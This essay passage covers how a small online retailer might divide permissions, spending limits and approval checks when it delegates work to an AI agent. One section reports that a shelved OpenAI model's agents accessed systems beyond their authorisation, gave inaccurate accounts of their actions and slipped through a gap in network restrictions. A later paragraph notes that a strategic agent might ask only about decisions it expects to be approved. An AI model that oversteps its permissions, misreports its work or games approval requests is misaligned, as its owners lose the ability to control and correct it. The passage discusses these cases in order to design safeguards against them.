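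The arguments from information and speed support giving an agent permission to decide, which the retailer can withdraw at any time, but not a lasting right to decide. The agent has the same information and speed even if its permission may end tomorrow. A mine manager, by contrast, may need a lasting right to protect work she has already done.

### When agents exceed their authorisation

The property-rights theory also assumes that subordinates carry out an owner's orders, because the owner can replace anyone who refuses. But in 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond what people had authorised. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had accessed government websites and other systems in ways researchers said they should not have. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned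 to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. In some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

The same model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

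These reports are weak evidence about the agents a retailer could buy, because they don't give the frequency of such behaviour and they describe a model that OpenAI decided not to release. But they show that an agent may disobey an order even when the person who gave it had the right to do so.

So the way the retailer sets a limit matters. If it only instructs the agent not to spend more than $2,000, the limit depends on the agent's compliance. The retailer then has formal authority over further spending, but the agent may have real authority. A card that declines further payments doesn't depend on the agent's compliance. Technical limits can also fail. Digital Trends reports that one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions.

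Dismissal is also less useful as a threat against an AI agent. A mine manager who wants to keep her job has a reason to obey. The retailer can cancel an agent's token to prevent further harm with it, but the threat of cancellation gives an agent with no stake in the job no reason to behave better. Replacing it with another copy of the same model won't help either, because the copy will have the same tendencies. Without a stake, the agent has no investment that needs protecting, but it is also harder to discipline. The retailer has to rely on the agent's training and on limits that don't depend on its cooperation.

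Inaccurate reports from the agent weaken the retailer's control further, because the retailer can't correct a decision it doesn't know about. The retailer should check the agent's work against the marketplace's order records and the card statement instead of relying on the agent's summary.

### The retailer's two jobs compared

The retailer needs to give the agent very different permissions for the two jobs. A sensible division might be:

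| Asset | To restock forty products | To raise the shop's profit | Decisions to keep from the agent in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace account | Update stock figures for those products | Set prices, add products and run promotions | Changing the recovery details or closing the account |
| Email account | Write to three suppliers | Answer customers and find new suppliers | Making long commitments or resetting passwords |
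| Card | Pay the three suppliers, up to a monthly limit | Buy anything the shop needs, up to the limit | Raising the limit |
| Cloud server | Read the stock records | Change the website and run sales forecasts | Deleting records or creating credentials |

The restocking agent might waste a month's budget on baking tins that don't sell. The profit-seeking agent can lose money much faster. If it misjudges a promotion and sells 300 items overnight at a loss of $10 each, the shop loses $3,000 without the agent charging anything to the card. A spending limit therefore protects the retailer much less in the open-ended job, and the retailer would also need to set a minimum price for each product.

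An open-ended mandate also makes legal responsibility harder to limit. Hadfield and Koh explain that the law generally holds a principal responsible for what an agent does within its actual authority or its apparent authority, which is the authority it seems to others to have. If the restocking agent orders a delivery van, the retailer can argue that the purchase was outside the agent's job. That argument is weaker if the retailer told the agent to do whatever would raise profit.

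But narrow permissions have costs. Suppose all three suppliers run out of baking tins in early December, so the restocking agent has to stop and ask the retailer. If the shop loses $150 of profit a day and the retailer takes two days to reply, the delay costs $300. An agent with more freedom could have found a fourth supplier within minutes. The retailer could avoid most of this cost by letting the agent use any supplier for orders under $200, which adds only a small risk.

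The retailer could also give the agent the open-ended job and require approval for each decision. Suppose checking a proposal takes three minutes of the retailer's time, worth $2. If two proposals in a hundred are bad and the retailer spots half of those, each check has a one per cent chance of preventing a bad decision. Checking is worthwhile only if a bad decision would cost more than $200. If the agent improved until only one proposal in two hundred was bad, the threshold would rise to $800.

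This calculation is too favorable to the retailer because it leaves out the good proposals the retailer will reject. If the retailer wrongly rejects one good proposal in a hundred, it loses almost as many good decisions as it prevents bad ones. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which the final decision should go to whoever corrects the most errors for each new one they introduce. Hadfield and Koh expect this to be a person in most cases for now, but they don't consider it inevitable.

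They also describe a fact-checking experiment in which it was nearly optimal to let the AI decide whenever it was confident enough and leave the rest to people. A retailer could use a similar rule, but it should also account for the amount at stake. An agent that is 99 per cent sure about a $20 order can go ahead. If it is equally sure about a $20,000 order, the expected loss may be as high as $200, which easily justifies a three-minute check.

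The retailer should decide for itself which decisions need its approval, rather than leave that to the agent, and where possible have the card issuer or the marketplace block them until it approves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to ask could show that it shares its owner's aims, because an agent that shares them loses little if the owner overrules it. But they warn that a strategic system could ask only about decisions on which it expects agreement.

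Other parties may also limit what the agent can do. Bryan considers the hardest obstacle to using AI agents to be getting partners, customers and regulators to let them act. A marketplace might accept software that updates stock figures but refuse an agent that negotiates with buyers. The retailer would then have to handle the negotiations itself, even if the agent could do so better.

The retailer can expand the agent's job in stages. It could start with restocking, then let the agent set prices on ten products for a month, above a fixed minimum, and compare their sales with those of similar products. A good restocking record would not be enough to justify this step, because restocking gives the agent little opportunity to show how it sets prices.
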